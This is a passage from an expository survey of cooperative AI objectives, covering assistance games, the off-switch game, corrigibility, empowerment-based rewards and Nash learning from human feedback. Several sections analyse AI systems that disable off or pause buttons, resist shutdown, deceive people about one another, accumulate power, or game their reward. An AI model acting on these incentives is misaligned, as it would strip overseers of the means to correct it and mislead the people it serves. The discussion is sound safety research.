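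Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning misses this because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In simulated navigation tasks, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that machines did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that simply collected the most reward. They acknowledge that the best pair of policies assumes perfect coordination, and that nobody can program the human to play their part. The game also has only one human, and Critch treats owners with conflicting goals as a further problem.

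### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the reward can remove that reason. In the game, being off is worth 0, and the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

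Suppose the machine thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

A faultless human would allow the action when it is good and switch the machine off when it is bad. Deferring to that human is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, good actions go ahead less often and some bad ones get through:

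0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is worth more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, *e* is 0.5 and deferring is worth 1, so the machine does better by disabling the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. For humans who do make mistakes, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

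But designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that understates what it knows proposes worse actions. This loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers often do have a reward function in mind, even if it is imperfect. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest that the machine should treat it as evidence of what they meant. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are thinking about:

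probability of the written reward, given the true one ∝ exp(β × *V*)

Here *V* is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The machine uses this relationship to infer the likely true rewards from the written one.

In the main example, an engineer, Alice, trains a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training environment has no lava, so Alice leaves lava out of the reward. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can infer almost nothing from the written reward about whether Alice minds lava.

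Suppose crossing lava would save time worth 5 units of reward, and the robot gives a 10 percent probability to a true reward that subtracts 100 for crossing. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain, so the robot goes around. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected loss is 1, and a robot that maximises expected reward would cross. The researchers therefore added risk-averse planning, which steers the robot away from states whose reward is very uncertain. In their simulations, this worked much better than taking the written reward literally, even when the robot had no built-in lava detector.

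The same method could help with a cooperative reward. If designers wrote the joint-profit reward for the two shops in a simulation without customers, the machine should remain unsure how much customers matter. But a machine so cautious that it avoids everything missing from its training environment may be of little use in a new one.

### Where Goodhart's law returns

An assistance game replaces the written reward with a prior over possible rewards and a model of how humans behave, and either can be wrong. If the prior gives a reward zero probability, no evidence can raise it. If none of the candidate rewards involves customers, the machine will attribute their complaints to something else.

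The model of the human matters because the same behaviour can fit many rewards. Someone who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma may care only about their own reward, or may have misread the payoff table. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that nobody can infer both what people want and how rational they are from behaviour without further assumptions about them.

A poor model can even leave the human unable to correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot each add one block to a partly built structure. The first possible goal requires both blocks at the side. The second requires one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

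The robot assumes that the human acts as if alone and chooses at random between equally good moves, so it expects a human with the first goal always to place a side block and a human with the second to do so half the time. If the robot starts with a probability *b* for the first goal, seeing a side block raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot still favours the second goal and puts its block on top. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the second goal and adds one at the side. A human who wants the first goal therefore can't get it if the robot starts with a probability of more than two thirds for the second.

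Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the human is trying to teach it. The robot then expects a human who wants the second goal to place a block on top, so it takes a block on the side to mean the first goal. One move is enough, whatever the robot believed before. The proof covers only games in which the human can signal without losing reward, and they tested the method only on this small building task. The robot will also build the wrong structure if a human wants the second goal but places a block on the side without thinking.

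The machine can also influence the behaviour it learns from. In the ideal game, manipulation is counterproductive. If the machine persuades the human to approve everything, approval carries no information, and deferring is worth 2 instead of 6. But a system that counted every approval as proof of a +10 action would score 10 each time it persuaded someone, even though the actions were worth 2 on average. The game also treats θ as fixed, so it doesn't cover machines that change what people want.

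### A fault in the machine's own reward

The off-switch theorem assumes that the machine has the right set of candidate rewards and interprets the human's choices correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error breaks this assumption. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's actual value and advises the machine. But one machine in ten has a sign error, which makes it value the −50 case at +54.

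The faulty machine expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the human says. It loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, and the average result is −1.05 even if everything else goes perfectly. An off switch doesn't help if the machine can ignore it. The machine is still uncertain about θ, but this makes no difference because it prefers the risky action under every θ.

Carey considers several repairs:

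- **Hard-code obedience to shutdown orders.** The human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. Working machines earn 1 and faulty ones stop at 0, for an average of 0.9. However, a faulty machine will avoid any situation in which the switch works, if it can.
- **Reward shutting down.** If the reward is large enough, machines without the fault shut themselves down too, and nobody gets anything done.
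- **Compensate the machine for what shutdown costs it.** This works if avoiding the switch is slightly costly. It fails if avoiding it brings a slight benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's hardware.

Milli and colleagues proposed that the machine obey orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts them, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey replies that this check can also fail. A machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one may predict the human's choices perfectly during the trial, then choose the bad action every time.

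Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a module could be compatible with assistance games. The examples don't show how common these faults are, but the objection is persuasive because people need an off switch most when other safeguards have failed.

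### When the machine has learned enough

Even without a fault, the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns. If the action is good with probability *p* and the human misjudges it with probability *e*, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. When acting looks better than switching off, the machine stops deferring once *e* exceeds 1 − *p*, the probability that its own best guess is wrong.

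| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Machine stops deferring if the human's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is reasonable if the machine's confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a machine with a bad prior can become just as confident, and then it will ignore people who are right.

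Other sources of information further weaken the machine's incentive to defer. Suppose a slow test would reveal for certain whether the action in the first row is good. Waiting for the test is worth 6, while deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 5. If the human might switch the machine off before the test finishes, the machine has a reason to disable the switch first. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a related result by Garber and colleagues, in which even a machine that shares the human's goals may resist shutdown because it has private information.

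One reply is that designers should keep the machine from becoming more confident than the evidence justifies. This helps, but it requires a good prior. Other proposals don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies the machine's goal so that it accepts updates, and *The Oversight Game* describes a proposal by Nayebi that ranks some objectives strictly above others. *The Veto Variable* calls the off-switch result the strongest reply to its concerns about machines resisting human control, but conjectures that real systems will more often have settled goals than uncertain ones.

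### From small games to Minecraft

Assistance games are hard to solve because the machine has to plan for everything it might later learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made the calculation exponentially easier in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by using the fact that the human already knows the reward. Even so, experiments remained small, with fewer than 20 possible goals.

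In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a much larger game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human sees a plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the reward, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best tuned version built 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

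AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

Training also required a simulated human. Models that simply maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted better but built too slowly. The researchers combined imitation with planning, which came close to human speed. They then compared several assistants working with this simulated human:

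| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human builders | 240 | 2% |
| Then fine-tuned to imitate a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If someone removed a block from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero often removed the other excess blocks.

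This is good evidence that a machine can help people while uncertain about a complex goal. It is a weaker test of Goodhart's law, because every goal was a complete plan of a house and the reward measured progress towards it exactly. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest simulating the user with one model and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task, but that judge would again be a proxy.

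*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as *T*³ᐟ⁴, or as the square root of *T* if both players share a string of random numbers. Ignoring constants, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds would average about 0.1 or 0.01 per round, respectively. The guarantee for the slower rate is measured against about 63 percent of the best possible joint reward, and it requires the human to follow an algorithm too.

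*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model assistants that must decide whether to ask a question or act. Its system, REVOIR, lists and weights possible interpretations of a request. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much those answers would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. With the off-switch numbers, a question that reveals the truth raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so it is worth asking if the burden is less than 4.

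In a simulated household where the assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct its answers afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models rarely asked for clarification, and generally asked even less when the researchers let them reason for longer.

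REVOIR looks only one step ahead. On the question-answering test, it relied on a language model to estimate how good its answers were, and language models also played the users. When people checked the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject answers, they agreed with 72 of 89. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say the system still needs testing with real people.

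## Rewarding an AI for people's power to reach their goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have proposed an AI that would try to keep everyone able to reach a wide range of goals. Unlike the machine in an assistance game, it wouldn't need to find out what a person wants. They set out the objective in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It is probably the most fully specified recent welfare function for an AI that affects many people, and it combines people's power instead of their payoffs.

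The idea resembles Amartya Sen's capability approach in welfare economics, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do. Heitzig and Potham build their objective in stages. At each stage they list axioms that a reasonable formula should meet, then prove which formulas meet them.

### One person's power

The AI, which they call the robot, needs a world model that predicts what each action leads to, and a list of goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is at home. A person's *capability* *C* for a goal is the chance that they would reach it if they tried, reduced for delay:

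- *C* = 1 if the goal already holds
- *C* = 0 if the process has ended without it
- *C* = γ × (expected *C* at the next step) otherwise

With γ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of about 0.97. The main axiom is independence, which means that a possibility shared by two prospects doesn't affect which is better. Independence and other conditions, such as giving unreachable goals a value of zero, determine the formula up to a change of scale. Heitzig and Potham use the simplest version.

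They then combine a person's capabilities into *individual power*, measured in bits:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1

The sum runs over all the goals, including ones the person couldn't reach together. With ζ = 2 and two possible outcomes, it gives:

| Situation | Capabilities | Power |
|---|---|---|
| The person can bring about either outcome | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
| The same outcome happens whatever they do | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
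| A coin toss decides, whatever they do | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 bit |

If ζ were 1, the last two rows would both give 0 bits. The axiom that reliable capabilities are better than uncertain ones rules this out. Under another axiom, reducing every capability by the same factor must not change which situation is better, so the formula raises capabilities to a power. The logarithm comes from requiring that the bits from unrelated choices add up. For example, two independent choices between two outcomes make four combined goals, or 2 bits.

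An older measure, *empowerment*, is how much a person's actions could influence the future, whatever their goals. In a world without chance, it equals the logarithm of the number of different futures the person can produce. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses a related measure to train a language-model assistant to write the predictable parts of a text and leave the important decisions to the person.

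Empowerment is measured without reference to people's goals, which can be a weakness. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven switches unrelated to those goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8³ = 512 different futures, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other policy freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. That allows only 13 futures (one for each goal at each of three arrival times, plus one in which the person reaches none), or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the first policy, even though it blocks every goal. Individual power is higher under the second policy, which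 gives the person 2 bits.

### Adding up power across people

A robot that empowers only its user can take power away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to maximise one user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. In 27 to 56 percent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. In one layout, the assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

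Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the first assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Another drawback of a plain sum is that a large enough gain for one person can offset another's total loss.

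Heitzig and Potham limit such trade-offs by giving each person a penalty that shrinks as their power grows:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum runs over people, and the *inequality parameter* ξ is above zero. With ξ = 1, a person with 0 bits adds a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit adds 1/2, and a person with 2 bits adds 1/4. If two people have 2 bits each, the total is 1 bit. If one has 3 and the other has 1, the total is only 0.68. These axioms do most of the work:

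- **Anonymity:** it doesn't matter which person has which amount of power.
- **Independence:** people whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which is better.
- **Disempowerment focus:** adding an all-powerful person changes nothing.
- **Delay invariance:** reducing everyone's capabilities by the same factor doesn't change the ranking.
- **Inequality aversion:** moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, provided that it doesn't reverse their positions.

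The first three axioms lead to a sum with one term per person. Delay invariance limits that term to three shapes, which are a straight line, a curve that rises ever faster and a curve that levels off. Inequality aversion selects the curve that levels off. An alternative axiom, limited trade-off, selects the same curve. It says that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset.

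The levelling off protects a person's last real choice. Suppose *k* + 1 people have 1 bit each. Their penalties add up to

(*k* + 1) × 2^(−ξ)

If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's penalty alone is 1, and the others' penalties stay above zero however much power they gain. The new sum is therefore more than 1. If the old sum was at most 1, no gain to the others can make up for the loss. This is the case whenever

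*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 3, the limit is seven other people. A person with 1 bit has a penalty of 1/8, so the penalties of eight such people add up to exactly 1.

The guarantee fails with an eighth other person, because the others' gains outweigh the loss if all eight rise above 2 bits. The protection is very weak in a large population. With ξ = 3 and a million others at 1 bit each, a gain of about 0.0000034 bits per person outweighs one person's loss of all choice. Protecting that person against any gains to eight billion others would require ξ to be about 33, which would make the total depend almost entirely on the least powerful people. The 2025 version used ξ = 1, which protects a person against gains to only one other.

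The formula also limits inequality of power, but not necessarily of resources. If power rises in proportion to resources, the robot splits them equally. But suppose it has one unit to divide between two people, and each person's power in bits is the square of their share. With ξ = 1, the total penalty is 1.68 for an equal split and 1.5 if one person gets everything, so the robot leaves the other with nothing.

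### Power over time and the robot's choices

The robot also has to compare power now with power later. The *long-term total* is

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−η*P*ₜ))^ρ]

Here *P*ₜ is the total across people at time *t*, E is the average over what might happen, and γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. The axioms are much like the earlier ones, with two additions. Putting the same history before two futures must not change their ranking, which forces a constant discount rate, and earlier power must count for more than later power. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that penalises uneven power over time (through η) and uncertainty (through ρ).

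With η = 1 and γᵣ = 0.9, a steady 2 bits over two periods gives a long-term total of 1.07. Starting with 3 bits and falling to 1 gives 0.80, and starting with 1 and rising to 3 gives 0.71. If ρ = 1, the formula also has a step-by-step form like the Bellman equation, so a robot could learn it with fairly standard methods:

2^(−*L*(now)) = 2^(−η*P*(now)) + γᵣ × E[2^(−*L*(next))]

The robot doesn't always take the action with the best result. Its probability of choosing an action is proportional to

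2^(β*Q*)

where *Q* is the long-term total that the action leads to, adjusted for uncertainty, and β sets how strongly the robot favours better actions. This is *soft maximisation*. If one of two actions is better by 1 bit, the robot chooses it two thirds of the time when β = 1 and 97 percent of the time when β = 5.

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham worked out what such a robot would do in several small models. In the first, it chooses how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. Mistakes become more common as the menu grows. If β*ₕ* measures how reliably the person chooses, the best number of options is about

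(e^β*ₕ* − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β*ₕ* = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19:

| Options offered | Chance of picking the intended one | Person's power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

Heitzig and Potham contrast this robot, which they say avoids overwhelming people, with one that maximises empowerment and would offer as many options as possible. But the limit is loose. With ζ = 2, anyone who is reasonably reliable on short menus still chooses wrongly almost half the time at the best menu size. With ζ = 10, the robot would offer about two options, and the person would choose correctly 95 percent of the time.

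In the second model, the person orders the robot to do A or B, and the robot can ask for confirmation before it acts. If an answer doesn't match, they start again. With a 10 percent error rate and γ = 0.99, the person's capability for either goal is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. The 2025 version gave two requests because it omitted the delay in the final, successful round. This calculation assumes the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that also values the person's later power asks more often, because the person keeps the choice until the robot acts.

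The robot also makes binding commitments. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a fully rational person can get either task and has 1 bit of power, with ζ = 2. If it simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't explain them, the person can only guess and has −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that, when the person is fully rational, a strictly maximising robot can do no better than commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway. The proof assumes the robot's world model is correct. In practice, a binding commitment would stop the robot from changing course after discovering a mistake.

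The 2025 simulation tested the objective in a small grid world. A locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. The researchers first trained a model of how the person would pursue each goal, then trained the robot with the person's power as its reward. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

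This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions without guessing the person's goal. But the simulation had only one person, so it didn't test the protection against inequality. It also didn't test whether the robot would disable its off switch, because the robot didn't have one. A robot that maximised empowerment would probably have opened the door too.

### Incentives that designers may not want

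Heitzig and Potham also looked for undesirable behaviour. In one model, the robot can disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button adds to the person's power because it gives them one more thing they can bring about, but using it costs them the robot's help. Suppose they can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and a working pause button adds one more. With γᵣ = 0.99 and ξ = η = 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives these results:

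| Goals the person can reach without the robot | The robot disables the pause button if the person would keep it paused for more than |
|---|---|
| 90 | 9.2% of the time |
| 50 | 1.0% of the time |
| 10 | 0.12% of the time |

So the more a person depends on the robot, the less readily it lets them pause it. The robot has less reason to leave a destroy button working, because the loss is permanent. In the first row's case, with a person who would pause the robot 1 percent of the time, the robot leaves the destroy button working only if the chance of its use in each period is below roughly one in a thousand.

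The robot may also give people false beliefs about one another. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people choose whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine each person's chance of reaching their goal:

| | Second person cooperates | Second person defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First person cooperates** | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| **First person defects** | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

This is a game of Chicken. If both people predict each other correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. If the robot convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this deception raises the total from −3.3 bits to −1.8.

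Finally, the robot may gain power faster than the people it helps. For example, it might open a series of boxes, each containing switches that control parts of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands over those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over the rest would take time and help no one. It then opens the next box, and it ends up with most of the switches. If a box opens only after someone has used the leftover switches from the previous one, the robot uses them.

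Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase measured human power. This is a fair defence against the charge of reward hacking if measured power is what the designers want, which is more plausible in some of the three cases than in others.

A robot that collects switches is pursuing its objective as written, since the objective has no term for the robot's own power. Collecting them becomes dangerous if the robot later breaks down or turns against people. Heitzig and Potham suggest building a small chance of this into the robot's world model, so that it plans for a future in which it is useless or works to reduce human power. This should also discourage the robot from making people dependent on it.

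The deception is also faithful in that both people have a good chance of getting what they wanted. But if either person also wants to know the truth about the other, the example omits that goal, and the earlier result on omitted attributes applies. Heitzig and Potham propose an extra penalty for differences between how people expect others to behave and how those others will behave.

The buttons are the hardest case. If the robot's help really is valuable enough, disabling a button follows from an objective that treats control over the robot as one goal among a hundred. Designers who see that control as a safeguard for all the other goals would have to give it special weight. If the robot overestimates its usefulness, disabling the button is reward hacking, and the people affected lose the means to correct the robot. They may also have no way to tell whether its estimate was right.

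### What the measure depends on

The robot calculates power from its own model of human behaviour, so a mistake in that model can make it reduce a person's power while trying to increase it. Suppose the person choosing from a menu has β*ₕ* = 3, but the robot estimates it as 5. The robot will then offer 147 options instead of 19. It calculates that the person has 5.2 bits of power, but they actually have 1.1, down from 2.4 with 19 options, and they pick the intended option only 12 percent of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantees apply to real people only to the extent that the model of the human is accurate.

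One suggested check uses records of real use to compare how often people achieve their goals with how often they would do so by chance. It is recommended only for monitoring, because rewarding a system on the result would corrupt the measurement.

Another weakness is that the score depends on how the goals are listed. A person's ability to reliably have a cup of tea adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm if the list has one goal for it, but 10 if the list has a separate goal for each of ten cups. A robot with any influence over the list could therefore raise its score without helping anyone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this kind of objective can game the choice of goals. They leave the fix to a companion paper and don't claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself.

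One remedy in the August version is to drop the separate list and treat every possible state, or every possible continuation of events, as a goal. This stops anyone from adding favourite goals by hand, but it makes power depend on how finely the world model divides the world. Again, a model that records the position of every cup produces more goals than one that records only whether the person has tea.

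Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and goal sets. A robot that learns its world model while being rewarded according to that model could raise its score by learning an inaccurate one. They call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

The measure also needs a definition of who counts as human. The disempowerment-focus axiom implies that adding anyone with less than unlimited power makes things worse, and in the formula each such person adds a penalty. When ξ = 3, seven people with 1 bit of power each have a total of 0.19 bits, and adding an eighth lowers it to 0. If the robot could influence how many people are in the sum, it would gain by preventing births, and it would also gain from deaths if the dead no longer counted. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by keeping the set of people in their models fixed, but they acknowledge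 that questions of population ethics will arise in larger settings.

### What soft maximisation can do

Heitzig and Potham give two main reasons for not having the robot always take the best-scoring action. First, some actions only seem to empower people, because the world model is wrong or the measure misses some aspect of power, and a robot that always maximised its score would seek those actions out. Second, sometimes choosing other actions lets the robot explore and improve its model. But it also means the robot sometimes takes actions it correctly expects to be worse.

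This reduces the damage from a bad measure but doesn't remove it. If a harmful action appears to be 1 bit better than a harmless one, a robot with β = 5 still chooses it 32 times as often. The effect of β also depends on the number of available actions. If one action is 1 bit better than each of a thousand others, the same robot chooses it only about 3 percent of the time, so a β that suits a small grid world could make a robot with many options behave almost at random.

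Randomness is also dangerous when some actions are catastrophic. In the example with the boxes, suppose that some switches would destroy the world. Any finite β leaves some chance that the robot will flip one. If the share of such switches rises from box to box, the robot eventually judges that opening another isn't worth the risk. With a lower β, the robot reaches this conclusion earlier but is also more likely to open the next box anyway. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could plan as if it were prone to mistakes and then act with a higher β.

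They also mention using the long-term total as a constraint. The robot would help a particular person by other means, such as an assistance game, and could take only actions that weren't expected to reduce humanity's long-term power. This would put less optimisation pressure on the measure than maximising it, although some versions of the constraint might leave the robot with no permissible action.

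## Replacing the reward with an equilibrium over human preferences

Maximising people's power still requires a numerical score for each outcome, but developers can do without one when people are judging a language model's answers. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training the model towards the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the answer people prefer wins.

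The game is zero-sum rather than cooperative, because one policy can win more often only if the other wins less often. In practice, both policies are usually versions of the same model. The method still bears on rewards for cooperation because it uses an equilibrium in place of a reward score, which some researchers expect to make reward hacking harder.

### The objective and its guarantee

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model that gives each answer a score *s*, assuming that

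probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + exp(*s*(B) − *s*(A)))

Chess ratings rest on the same idea. Nash learning instead fits a *preference model*, which reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. If *P*(π, π′) is the average probability that policy π beats policy π′, the objective is

π\* = the policy π that maximises the minimum of *P*(π, π′) over all rivals π′

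The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. No policy can guarantee more than half, because a rival could copy it. A theorem by John von Neumann shows that some policy guarantees half, since the two players have the same options and their chances of winning add up to 1.

There may be many such policies. If people are indifferent between all the answers, for instance, every policy is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues also study a version of the game that penalizes each player as its policy moves away from a reference policy. They introduce the penalty for cases where the preference model is more accurate on the reference policy's answers, or where the trained model has to stay close to a policy known to be safe. They prove that this version has exactly one equilibrium. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds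 the condition that the policies can produce the same answers as the reference policy.

The penalty weakens the original guarantee, which now applies to the penalised payoffs. If the penalty's weight is 0.1 and a rival policy is 1 unit further from the reference policy than the equilibrium policy is, the equilibrium policy might win only 40 percent of the actual comparisons.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

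Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. No set of scores can represent this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. The game still has an equilibrium, which gives each answer a third of the time:

| Policy | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 60% | 40% |
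| Half A, half B | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| One third each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Unless a policy gives all three answers equally often, some rival that always gives the same answer will beat it more than half the time. If the policy gives A more often than B, it loses to a rival that always answers C. If it gives B more often than C, it loses to one that always answers A, and if it gives C more often than A, it loses to one that always answers B.

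A group can have such preferences without any member being inconsistent. A fifth of people might rank the answers A, B, C, another fifth B, C, A, and another fifth C, A, B, while everyone else chooses at random. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60 to 40.

A reward model trained equally on all three pairs would give the answers equal scores. If support for A over B rose to 61 percent, A would get the highest score, and a model that maximised the score would always answer A, although 60 percent of people prefer C to A. The equilibrium would barely move, to about 32 percent A, 32 percent B and 35 percent C. Scores also depend on which pairs people compared. A reward model trained only on A against B and B against C would predict that 69 percent of people prefer A to C, when only 40 percent do. A preference model trained on the same two pairs could also be wrong about the third,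 but new data on that pair could correct its prediction without distorting its predictions for the other two.

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixed answer reflects the diversity of people's preferences. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but if A and B are the only answers and 60 percent of people prefer A, the equilibrium policy always gives A. The other 40 percent never get their choice, however strongly they feel. Cai and colleagues treat conflicts between groups as a separate problem, for which researchers use welfare functions across parties or rules that encourage honest reporting.

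Circular preferences also seem to be uncommon. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, found them in 1.4 percent of the triples they checked, using one preference model's judgements of real model outputs.

### Training against a moving opponent

A model that learns only to beat its latest version can cycle forever. If it favours A, the best reply is C, then B, then A again. The average of all its versions may approach one third each for A, B and C, but a developer wants to deploy a single model.

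Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, deals with this by blending the opponent with the reference policy. The current model and the blended opponent each write an answer. The preference model estimates the probability that the current model's answer wins, and the current model trains on that probability minus the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of answers, the latest version of the model itself converges to the penalised game's equilibrium. Training still uses a reward at every step, but the reward for a given answer changes with the opponent.

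On a summarising task, Munos and colleagues compared several models with one trained on a reward score, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The judge preferred a Nash-MD model with a lightly blended opponent over the reward-trained model in 59.8 percent of comparisons. It preferred a model trained purely against itself in 48.9 percent, and one trained only against the fixed starting policy in 14.8 percent. This supports the survey's point that training against a fixed opponent doesn't guarantee good performance against stronger ones. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with the reward-trained model isn't fair, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality.

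A small model trained with a later method from *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) reached a 33 percent win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). The small model had learned partly from GPT-4 Turbo itself, which supplied the preference labels and example answers for its training.

### Best-of-Nash

Developers can also apply the idea without training the language model. A common technique called Best-of-N has a model write *N* answers and returns the one with the highest reward score. The larger *N* is, the more this invites reward hacking. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, replace the last step with an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Best-of-Nash, works as follows:

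1. The language model writes *N* answers to the prompt.
2. A preference model compares every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 answers.
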